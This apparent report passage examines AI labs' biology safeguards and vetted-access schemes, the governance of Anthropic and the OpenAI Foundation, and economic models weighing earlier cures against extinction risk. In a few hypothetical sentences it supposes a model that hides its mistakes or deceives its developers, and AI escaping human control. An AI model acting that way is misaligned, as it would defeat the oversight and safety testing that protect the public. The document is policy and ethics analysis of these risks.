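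How much a researcher loses to a fallback depends on the task. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific research, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% in September and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. By November, newer versions of the two models scored 74.6% and 58.7%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards switched off. A protein designer who can use Opus may lose little, while a scientist who wants an agent to run a complex analysis may lose a lot. The science benchmark isn't limited to biology, so it gives only a rough idea of what biologists lose.

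Access came later than scientists might have hoped. In June Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would be able to join its vetted-access scheme "in the coming weeks". By August it had enrolled its first participants, but Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said other biologists and chemists would remain limited to Opus models for now. In September Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. By November life scientists could apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

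### Who bears the cost

Large drug companies are well placed to obtain exemptions from these restrictions because they have lawyers, security teams and biosafety officers who can complete an application and satisfy the conditions. A small university laboratory may have none of these staff. OpenAI's special access programme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, so it excludes scientists who have only an ordinary subscription.

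Biological safeguards may hinder researchers in poorer countries the most. Many of them study infectious diseases because those diseases are common where they live, and questions about dangerous viruses are the most likely to trigger a safeguard. If US organisations are admitted first, the scientists nearest an outbreak can end up waiting the longest for access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says the model has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since 11 September 2026, which helps those that can pass the checks.

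Patients are also harmed if a treatment arrives later because its developers couldn't use the best model. Nobody has measured that delay. It is probably short for most projects, since drug development takes years and researchers can still use other models. But a delay of a few weeks could matter more when scientists are designing a vaccine during an epidemic.

Weaker safeguards would shift risk onto other people. A scientist gets a faster answer and the lab gets the fee, but a biological attack could harm millions of people who had no say. Because the scientist and the lab would each bear at most a small part of that harm, they could agree to safeguards that are too weak for everyone else.

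OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that advanced AI should give an advantage to people defending against biological threats. OpenAI therefore pays for vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind for early warning systems, diagnostics and vaccines, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports. Developers must still pass vetting to get this free access.

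### Whether selling to drug companies weakens safeguards

Labs have a growing financial interest in letting biologists use their best models, and a classifier that blocks a paying chemist works against that interest. In CNBC's *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences to give researchers an AI efficiency boost* (2025), Kauderer-Abrams said Anthropic wanted life scientists everywhere to do "a meaningful percentage" of their work with Claude. The company also plans to expand its work with drug developers. OpenAI announced that its published prices for GPT-Rosalind would take effect in October 2026.

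That interest could lead a lab to loosen its safeguards or to make them more precise. The 85% fall in biology fallbacks doesn't show which Anthropic did, because a classifier can raise fewer false alarms either by telling requests apart better or by flagging fewer requests of every kind. Anthropic says it made the classifier more precise and also narrowed its safety margin. It checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement did not give the share of such requests the classifier catches.

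In the example with a million conversations, an 85% reduction would cut false alarms from 5,000 to 750. If the classifier still caught 99% of harmful conversations, it would miss one harmful conversation in every ten million conversations, and the change would be a clear improvement. If it caught only 90%, there would still be fewer interruptions, but it would miss one in every million, ten times as many. Outsiders would need both the false-alarm rate and the share of harmful conversations caught to know which had happened.

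The available evidence points more towards refinement. Anthropic relaxed the rules for everyday health questions first and kept the restrictions on professional drug research, where it could have earned more. Amodei also kept the biology classifiers when the finance team complained about their effect on profits. When business customers objected to the 30-day storage of their data, the company responded with a new system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud while safety monitoring continues. More than 100 customers, including some in health care, helped to develop it.

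Commercial pressure has still affected which users have to wait. Anthropic could have held Fable 5 back until it had a more precise biology classifier, but it estimates that this would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. It instead released the model with very broad restrictions, so programmers and other customers got it sooner while biologists had to wait to use it for their work. This probably didn't make the public less safe, since a broad filter blocks more of the dangerous requests along with the harmless ones.

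Vetted access lets a lab earn money from drug companies without weakening the safeguards for everyone else. But it also gives the lab a reason to approve doubtful applicants, because only approvals can bring in revenue. The US government's involvement in Anthropic's scheme may limit this somewhat. A serious incident would also be disastrous for a lab's business, but that is a weak deterrent if the staff who approve an application expect nothing to go wrong.

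## Charters, trusts and foundations

A lab's directors set limits for the employees who vet applicants for a biology model, and they decide how much profit the lab will give up for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed the usual rules about what directors must consider and who appoints them.

### Public benefit corporations

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Companies often pay directors partly in shares. Anthropic argues that all of this pushes directors to put shareholders' financial interests first.

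The sale of Twitter to Elon Musk in 2022 illustrates how directors' duties differ between an ordinary company and a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who says Twitter's directors would have had to accept Musk's offer even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. The offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest too.

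Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) the company filed before selling shares to the public. That purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance" of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

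The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found in the company's Delaware filings that its original 2021 purpose was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The newer wording gives directors slightly better grounds for caution, since a catastrophe could do lasting harm, although curing a disease is also a long-term benefit.

Delaware law doesn't rank the three interests. Directors meet their duty if they are well informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and make a decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the interests, not patients who want a cure sooner or people who fear a catastrophe. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The law therefore allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but rarely requires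 them to.

There is little experience of running large companies as public benefit corporations. Ortutay's listed examples are the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told her that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

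Public benefit status still leaves the choice of directors to shareholders. Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls the trust Anthropic's main innovation. The trustees jointly hold a special share that lets them elect directors but pays them nothing. They own no other stock in the company, according to Anthropic (2026), so they don't profit if it releases a model early.

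Ortutay explains how the company fills its seven board seats:

| Seats | Who chooses the directors | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Trust | Nobody |
| 3 | Other shareholders | The founders have 50.1% of these votes, so they can decide the result |
| 1 | The Trust nominates a candidate | The board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, must agree to any appointment or removal |

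Anthropic told investors that the directors linked to the Trust make up a majority of the board. That is true only if the seventh director counts as one of them. If the Trust wanted to stop a release that the founders supported, and three directors voted with each side, the seventh would decide the outcome. The Trust can't replace that director without the committee's consent.

The Trust can't give orders to Anthropic's managers. Gadinis says that if the Trust disagrees with the directors, it has to make the effort to remove them, and it may be unable to remove a majority.

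Anthropic gives the Trust's trustees the unredacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals, though all full-time employees get it too. The Trust can also ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and thinks it should at least do so next time. Requesting a review is a much milder step than dismissing a director, so the decision not to request one is a small reason to doubt that the Trust will confront the company.

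Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the registration statement as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees support them. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the Trust taking over once enough of them leave. Employees could strengthen or weaken the Trust, because many joined out of concern for safety but also own a great deal of stock.

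In June, before Anthropic published the registration statement, Fortune (2026) reported on an academic paper that found a different way to override the Trust, which is that a supermajority of the company's investors could end it. The paper still rated Anthropic's arrangement above OpenAI's, but concluded that neither company had resolved the tension between mission and profit.

In July 2026, the trustees were Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation. By November there were five trustees. Anthropic lists AI safety among the Trust's fields of expertise, but none of these four is mainly an AI safety researcher. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. It could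 probably recognise a badly run company, but it would need advice, much of it from Anthropic, to judge whether a new model might deceive its developers.

### A drug company's chief executive on the board

On 14 April 2026, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked whether the Trust really elects a majority and answered, "Kinda." The registration statement later supported his caution, because the founders will probably have a veto over the seventh seat.

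Novartis would gain from better AI models, and it works with Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Anthropic's rival Google. Directors normally stay out of votes on contracts with their own companies. It is less clear what Narasimhan should do when the board discusses how strictly to filter biology questions, since the decision could affect Novartis indirectly.

His background could also make him more patient. A director who is used to medicines taking years to test may see a three-month delay to an AI model as ordinary.

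Narasimhan's appointment suggests that the Trust considers medical expertise relevant to Anthropic's mission. It is not good evidence that the board would prioritise finding a cure over running a safety test, because he has only one of seven votes and Anthropic doesn't publish how its directors vote.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's registration statement commits it to balancing its mission with shareholders' interests, which is a weaker commitment than putting the mission first. The company warns on the cover that its governance is "novel" and that it is a "controlled company" under the Nasdaq stock exchange's rules, meaning that one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some rules on board independence.

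These warnings give directors some protection. An investor who bought shares after reading them can't easily claim surprise if Anthropic later gives up revenue for safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the company's public benefit status.

But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He says Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down alone, that its core plan was "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

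Directors could still vote to slow self-improvement, because the law lets them weigh the public benefit. But they would have to explain why they were voting against the business plan the company had just used to raise money from investors, while directors who wanted to continue could follow that plan.

### The Public Benefit Report

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years. Anthropic plans to publish its report publicly every year. The first came out in October 2026 and covers five goals, or "pillars". The table gives each pillar's name and meaning, taken from Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page, and its page count in the full document.

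| Pillar | What success would mean | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Developers can build and release powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm | 3 |
| AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | Developers everywhere work safely, and regulators enforce this | 3 |
| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve people and promote peace | 2 |
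| AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | Economic growth helps every person pursue a good life | 2 |
| AI's benefits are shared by everyone | Benefits and opportunities reach people everywhere | 2 |

Safety is the first pillar and takes up half of the 12 pages. But Anthropic does not say that the pillars are listed in order of priority, or that directors should give up progress on the fourth to protect safety.

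The evidence for the benefits is easier to picture. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the company's president, Daniela Amodei, describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The office's staff now produce a situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, an aid team used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases and showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present.

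Those are real uses of AI, but they are not in themselves improvements in health. A faster report may or may not help doctors contain Ebola. The team is right to investigate the gap in the birth figures, but some of the women may have given birth elsewhere.

Amodei reports that cybersecurity teams used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. That helps protect the public from hackers, but it is little evidence that Claude itself will behave well. The Frontier Safety Roadmap has goals more closely related to Claude's behavior, but Anthropic has met some of them just by doing the planned work. It met a goal on ambitious research projects by choosing and starting two, and another by writing an internal report on data retention.

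The first pillar is also harder to prove than the others. Each clinic that benefits from Claude adds to the evidence for the fourth and fifth pillars, and a failed project elsewhere doesn't cancel it. A year without a disaster is only weak evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe, and a single disaster could outweigh all the years without one. Tests by outsiders who are free to publish bad results would be stronger evidence. Anthropic wrote the assessment, and the Trust added two pages of comments at the end.

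Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund for the public good that will hold 5% of the company's shares, if shareholders approve. The board can add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the fund can't act as an independent check on the company.

Anthropic's safety research and applied biomedical research will mostly stay outside the fund. Anthropic says both have "for-profit value", so it keeps them inside the company. Both therefore count towards the mission and compete for the company's own budget, and Anthropic has stated no rule about which comes first.

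### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that controls OpenAI's business. It appoints the company's directors and can replace them. The current structure dates from a reorganisation in October 2025, which left the foundation with about 26% of the company.

OpenAI's foundation has stronger formal powers over safety than Anthropic's Trust does. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. A committee of the foundation can require safety measures and stop the release of a model.

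But the same people held most of the seats on both boards when the reorganisation took effect, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves. One expert told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreements so it could sell shares to the public at a good price.

The foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, benefits all of humanity. The agreements put that mission above profit in safety decisions. Because the mission covers both safety and cures, the agreements don't give safety priority over cures.

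In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", without announcing how it would divide the money. It now describes resilience as technical work to maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks, which is broader than safety research. It has since added a third programme, for civil society and philanthropy.

Health has had a more visible start than resilience. The foundation launched AI for Alzheimer's in April 2026 and Public Data for Health in September, the latter with more than $125 million in grants, or about 0.5% of the $25 billion. Mahajan and Trefethen give no amount for the Alzheimer's programme, and the foundation's home page lists none for resilience. With so much of the money still to come, one large grant could put resilience ahead.

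Mahajan and Trefethen justify the health grants by arguing that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough reason to pay for them. The argument applies at least as well to independent research on how future models might deceive their developers. Drug companies can eventually earn money from better data, but few customers will pay for such safety research.

Grants to outsiders also don't affect how OpenAI divides its own compute or when it releases a model. The foundation influences those decisions through its power to appoint directors, so the membership of its own board matters more than the size of its grants. On 9 September 2026, the foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board. Christiano, who led the 2017 research on learning from human preferences, has worked on AI safety for most of his career. He can judge technical claims about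 safety that most directors would have to take on trust, but he is only one member of the board.

The foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. Suppose OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, the foundation still owns 26% of it, and a long safety delay cuts the company's value by 5%. The foundation's stake would fall by $13 billion, more than half of what it has promised for health and resilience. Its directors could then sincerely believe that delaying a model would leave less money for research that helps patients.

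### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI teams belong to ordinary companies, with no trust or foundation above them. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google's founders still hold a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, while Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. Google featured the motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its first public share sale in 2004, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding.

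Directors of an ordinary company can still delay a dangerous model. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision made in good faith, and the directors can argue that an accident would hurt shareholders too. Public benefit status matters most when caution would cost shareholders money and bring them nothing in return, such as when it means refusing a very generous takeover offer. Alphabet and Microsoft also have large, profitable businesses outside AI, so they may be able to afford a delay more easily than a lab with a better charter but less money.

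### Whether a broad purpose can settle a conflict

Suppose a new model could speed up work on a malaria vaccine, but safety researchers want three more months to find out whether it hides its mistakes. An Anthropic director could vote to release it because a vaccine would be a long-term benefit to humanity, or to wait because the company promised to develop AI responsibly. Delaware law accepts either vote if the director is well informed and has no personal stake.

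Anthropic's charter doesn't define "responsible". A natural reading is that the word is a condition on everything else in the company's purpose, which would rank safety first because no benefit could justify an irresponsible release. But a director could answer that it is irresponsible to withhold a useful model while people die of malaria.

Labs write more precise rules than those in their charters, but they put them in policies that they can change themselves. Anthropic, for example, promised not to release a model without guaranteed protections, then dropped the promise early in 2026. The purpose stated in its charter is harder to change, but it is too vague to have prevented this.

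Defenders of a broad purpose can reply that nobody can list every danger in advance. A charter that mentioned only biological weapons, for instance, would give directors no grounds to refuse a profitable contract for mass surveillance. With a broad purpose, they can turn down any plan they think would harm people, even if it would make shareholders richer.

Anthropic has made several decisions of this kind, such as delaying Claude Mythos and refusing the Pentagon's terms, and Mowshowitz accepts that they were costly, though not always freely chosen. They show that a public benefit corporation can turn down money. But there is no public sign that the Trust compelled any of them, and Amodei might have made the same choices at an ordinary company that he controlled. Anthropic was also privately owned at the time. It has been listed only since 19 November 2026, so it is too early to know what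 its board will do when public shareholders object.

OpenAI provides the clearest case of a board using its full legal power. On 17 November 2023, the directors of its non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The case shows that a board can have the legal right to remove a chief executive and still lose if the staff won't work for anyone else. It doesn't show how a clear safety dispute would end, because the directors had not been refusing a particular unsafe product.

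Anthropic's Trust could face the same problem, since Anthropic's employees own stock and can help the founders overrule the Trust. Publicity might help the Trust more than its votes. Gadinis thinks the pressure on a listed company to answer questions could be as powerful as its governance structure. If a director resigned over a release and explained why, investors and regulators would hear about it at once.

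A charter could settle the conflict in advance by forbidding the release of any model that fails a specified safety test, whatever its benefits. None of these labs appears to have such a rule in its charter. The rule would be far easier to enforce than a duty to benefit humanity, but it would also apply during an epidemic, when the blocked model might help design a vaccine.

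## Weighing earlier cures against the risk of catastrophe

A director who has to choose between an earlier malaria vaccine and three more months of safety tests is weighing some deaths against others. If AI will save lives, more people die with each year of delay, but each year of haste may cause far more deaths if it makes AI more likely to escape human control and kill everyone. Philosophers and economists have built simple models to compare the two losses.

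### The cost of a year's delay

About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population.

Suppose a lab could build a very powerful AI now, with a probability p0 that it kills everyone. If the lab waits t years, safety research lowers that probability to p1, but people keep dying at a yearly rate m. Suppose also that an AI that works ends all these deaths.

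If the lab goes ahead, a person alive today survives with probability 1 − p0. If it waits, the person has to live through the delay and then survive the launch. People alive today therefore gain from waiting when

(1 − p1)(1 − m)^t > 1 − p0

With m at 0.75% and p0 at 10%, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk below 9.32%, a cut of 0.68 percentage points. For smaller starting risks, the required cut is closer to 0.75 points. As a rule of thumb, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about three-quarters of a percentage point.

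The assumption that AI would prevent every death is extreme, because people also die in accidents and wars, and new drugs have to pass human trials. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 6.2 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by about 0.07 percentage points would be enough to justify that delay.

The table starts from a risk of 10% and gives the level the risk has to fall below for the delay to pay.

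| Delay | AI would prevent all deaths | AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.3% | 9.93% |
| 5 years | 6.5% | 9.66% |
| 10 years | 3.0% | 9.32% |

If AI would prevent all deaths, a delay of more than 14 years can't be worthwhile even if it removes the risk of catastrophe completely, because more than 10% of today's population would die in the meantime.

Counting years of life instead of lives can further reduce the estimated harm from delay. If AI cured diseases but didn't stop ageing, a typical person it saved might be 75 and gain ten years, while the average victim of a catastrophe would lose about 40 years.

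### What people might risk for wealth and longer lives

Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's potential benefits. His first model includes only economic benefits. In it, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and each year of using AI carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. He values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, based on US figures of about $250,000 and $40,000.

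If the yearly risk is 1%, the expected loss is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should use the AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and they should stop at once. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration, and both fall well within the range of experts' uncertainty.

The faster extra money loses its value to people, the sooner they should stop using an AI that carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Economists describe this loss of value with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and in the model people should use the AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer if they survived, after taking a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ is 2, extra money matters much less to the rich, and people should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer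 and have taken a 4% risk.

In Jones's second model, people decide once whether to use an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, and they face the whole risk of extinction immediately. In one version, medical advances from the AI also cut mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk people should accept.

| How fast extra money loses value (γ) | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
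|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Medicine matters so much because longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". A simplified calculation explains most of the increase in acceptable risk. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so the value of life is roughly proportional to 1 divided by the sum of the discount and mortality rates. Halving mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year raises that figure from 50 (1/0.02) to 66.7 (1/0.015). People could accept a 25% chance of losing the 66.7 and be no worse off than with the 50. By contrast, when γ is 2, even infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

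For people who don't put an unusually high value on extra wealth, then, the argument for taking a large risk depends mostly on medicine. But Jones's cut-offs are for a choice between using the AI now and never using it. Someone who would accept a 29% risk on those terms might still prefer to wait two years and face a 10% risk. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety research can still lower the danger. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses, and a correction to the code in August 2025 showed that some pauses were worthwhile.

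### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He considers only people alive now, and assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it is built, he assumes medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

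If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, people can expect longer lives from a launch as long as

(1 − p0) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting to his model. The table gives the delay that maximises life expectancy for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. With progress of 10% a year, a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year.

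| Safety progress per year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting brings little benefit if safety research is nearly useless, and only a short wait is needed if the research is extremely productive. The longest delays are warranted when the risk is high and safety research makes slow but real progress.

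These delays are probably too short. To match a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the actual rate of 0.75%. If the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, delaying for a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, a full year's delay would have to lower the risk by slightly more than that to be worthwhile, so he gets a delay of only eight months. At the actual rate, the same formula gives about 11 years. The best delay is somewhat shorter, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but it is much closer to 11 years than to eight months.

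Caring less about the distant future can also lengthen the delay. If people discount future years by 3%, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of launching now. But the best choice under the model can still be a terrible gamble. In a version that includes discounting, better lives after the launch and some aversion to risk, people who face a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year should wait 8.4 years and then launch despite a 20.6% chance that everyone dies.

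Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In one of his scenarios, a 1.3-year pause at that point cuts the risk of catastrophe by nearly half. He therefore favours moving quickly towards highly capable AI and then pausing before its full release. This works only if the lab can study the system without losing control of it, and if rivals leave the lab enough time to do so.

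Earlier medical advances would strengthen the case for waiting. If existing or specialised AI greatly reduced deaths from disease, fewer people would die during a delay. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, the best pause for a 50% starting risk lengthens to 6.3 years if mortality falls to that of healthy 20-year-olds before launch. A lab's success with today's medical models could therefore be a reason to wait longer before launching its next general model.

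### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counts everyone who might ever live. He argued that a delay wastes only a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, whereas extinction would lose all of it, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. If only people alive today count, lowering the risk from 10% to 9% justifies a delay of about 18 months.

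Bostrom has not withdrawn the earlier argument. In comments on an online copy of the newer paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not endorse its viewpoint as the whole truth, but that it could be part of a more complex view. One reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments in practice spend far more on the living than on distant generations.

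People can care more about the living and still care a great deal whether humanity survives. Many people want their grandchildren to have children, and a calculation based only on their own years of life leaves that wish out.

Giving more weight to the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. With infinite wealth and γ at 2, reducing the discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings no medical gains. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all later generations live longer too. But this result again assumes that people who refuse the gamble never get those longer lives. If a safer AI could provide them ten years later, future generations would lose almost nothing from the delay.

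### The consent of the people at risk

Even if the odds are good, a lab may have no right to take the gamble for everyone. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers first, but the labs have asked few or none of the world's eight billion people.

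Häggström wants AI development to have democratic consent, given by well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. Doctors need each patient's informed consent before they operate, but he doesn't think this rule can simply be applied to AI. If every person on Earth had a veto, nobody could carry out any project that affects many people. In his reply to Bostrom, *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests that developers of superintelligence should need the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

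In the online discussion, Jan Kulveit made the related objection that Bostrom's surgery comparison ignores the patient's own wishes. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the risks can still inform the decision, even though the patient presumably makes it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify a lab acting on the result, since a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the odds are good.

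Delay also affects people who haven't agreed to it, such as a patient who dies a year before a cure arrives. A healthy majority could vote for a pause that most terminally ill people would reject. Still, exposing someone to a new danger seems different from delaying a cure that nobody has invented, and it usually needs a stronger justification. AP-NORC found that most US adults think AI is developing too fast, which suggests that the labs don't yet have the public's consent even in their own country.

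Consent also matters because the people in charge may judge the gamble differently from everyone else. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised to find that accepting risks of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole. Binder also worried that it would be rational for selfish people who value their own survival to accept even higher risks.

### Who would receive the cures

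How much a delay harms someone depends on their chance of dying during it. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at 10%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, with about a 0.07% chance of dying within the year, benefits from a one-year delay if it cuts that risk by as little as 0.06 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying needs a cut of 4.7 points. A patient with more than a 10% chance of dying is worse off with the delay even if it makes AI perfectly safe.

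Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favors a shorter delay. Older people may prefer a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but he thinks younger people's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out. In Jones's model, too, poorer people have reason to accept more risk, because extra income improves their lives more.

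Both arguments depend on the worst-off sharing in the benefits. Yet many children still die of malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea, which doctors already know how to prevent or treat. If cures developed with AI reached only rich countries, a person in a poor one would face the whole risk of catastrophe and get no medical benefit from faster progress. Any delay that made AI even slightly safer would be in that person's interest. A lab that justifies its speed by the needs of the sick and poor therefore needs a credible plan for getting treatments to them.

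### Disagreement over the probabilities

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It also cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Others reject the premise, including a respondent quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) who said that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all".

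The simple formula can show how much this disagreement matters. If AI would prevent all deaths, a one-year delay has to achieve the following:

| Risk if the lab launches now | Cut needed, in percentage points | Cut as a share of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 | 75% |
| 10% | 0.68 | 7% |
| 20% | 0.60 | 3% |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.8% |

Someone who thinks the risk is 1% should favor a delay only if a year of research could remove three-quarters of that risk, while someone who thinks it is 20% needs to expect only a small reduction. They could therefore agree about how effective safety research is and still disagree about whether to delay.

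Some people would instead set a fixed limit on the risk. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. That amounts to an expected 166 million deaths, about as many as occur worldwide in 2.7 years. Häggström points out that such a limit can't apply separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 35 of them.

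Häggström thinks developers should have to demonstrate that the risk is small before they release a model. That seems reasonable, since they create the danger and know the most about their systems. But nobody can yet prove that a highly capable AI is safe, so a strict version of the rule could amount to an indefinite ban on releasing one.

### Whether delay would make AI safer

Delay helps only if people use the time well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a scenario in which developing AI at full speed for 18 months leads to a 75% chance of permanently losing control of it. A lab that does safety research first and delays each stage of development by at most a year could reduce this chance to 8%, but customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These results require safety research to be roughly 70% as productive as Gan's central assumption.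 Nobody has measured its productivity, and if it is much lower, achieving the same reduction in risk could take years.

A delay could also increase the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom warns that development could move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military programmes. If chips and methods kept improving during a pause, AI could advance abruptly once the pause ended. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) adds that a safe superintelligence might protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, so waiting for it leaves them exposed for longer.

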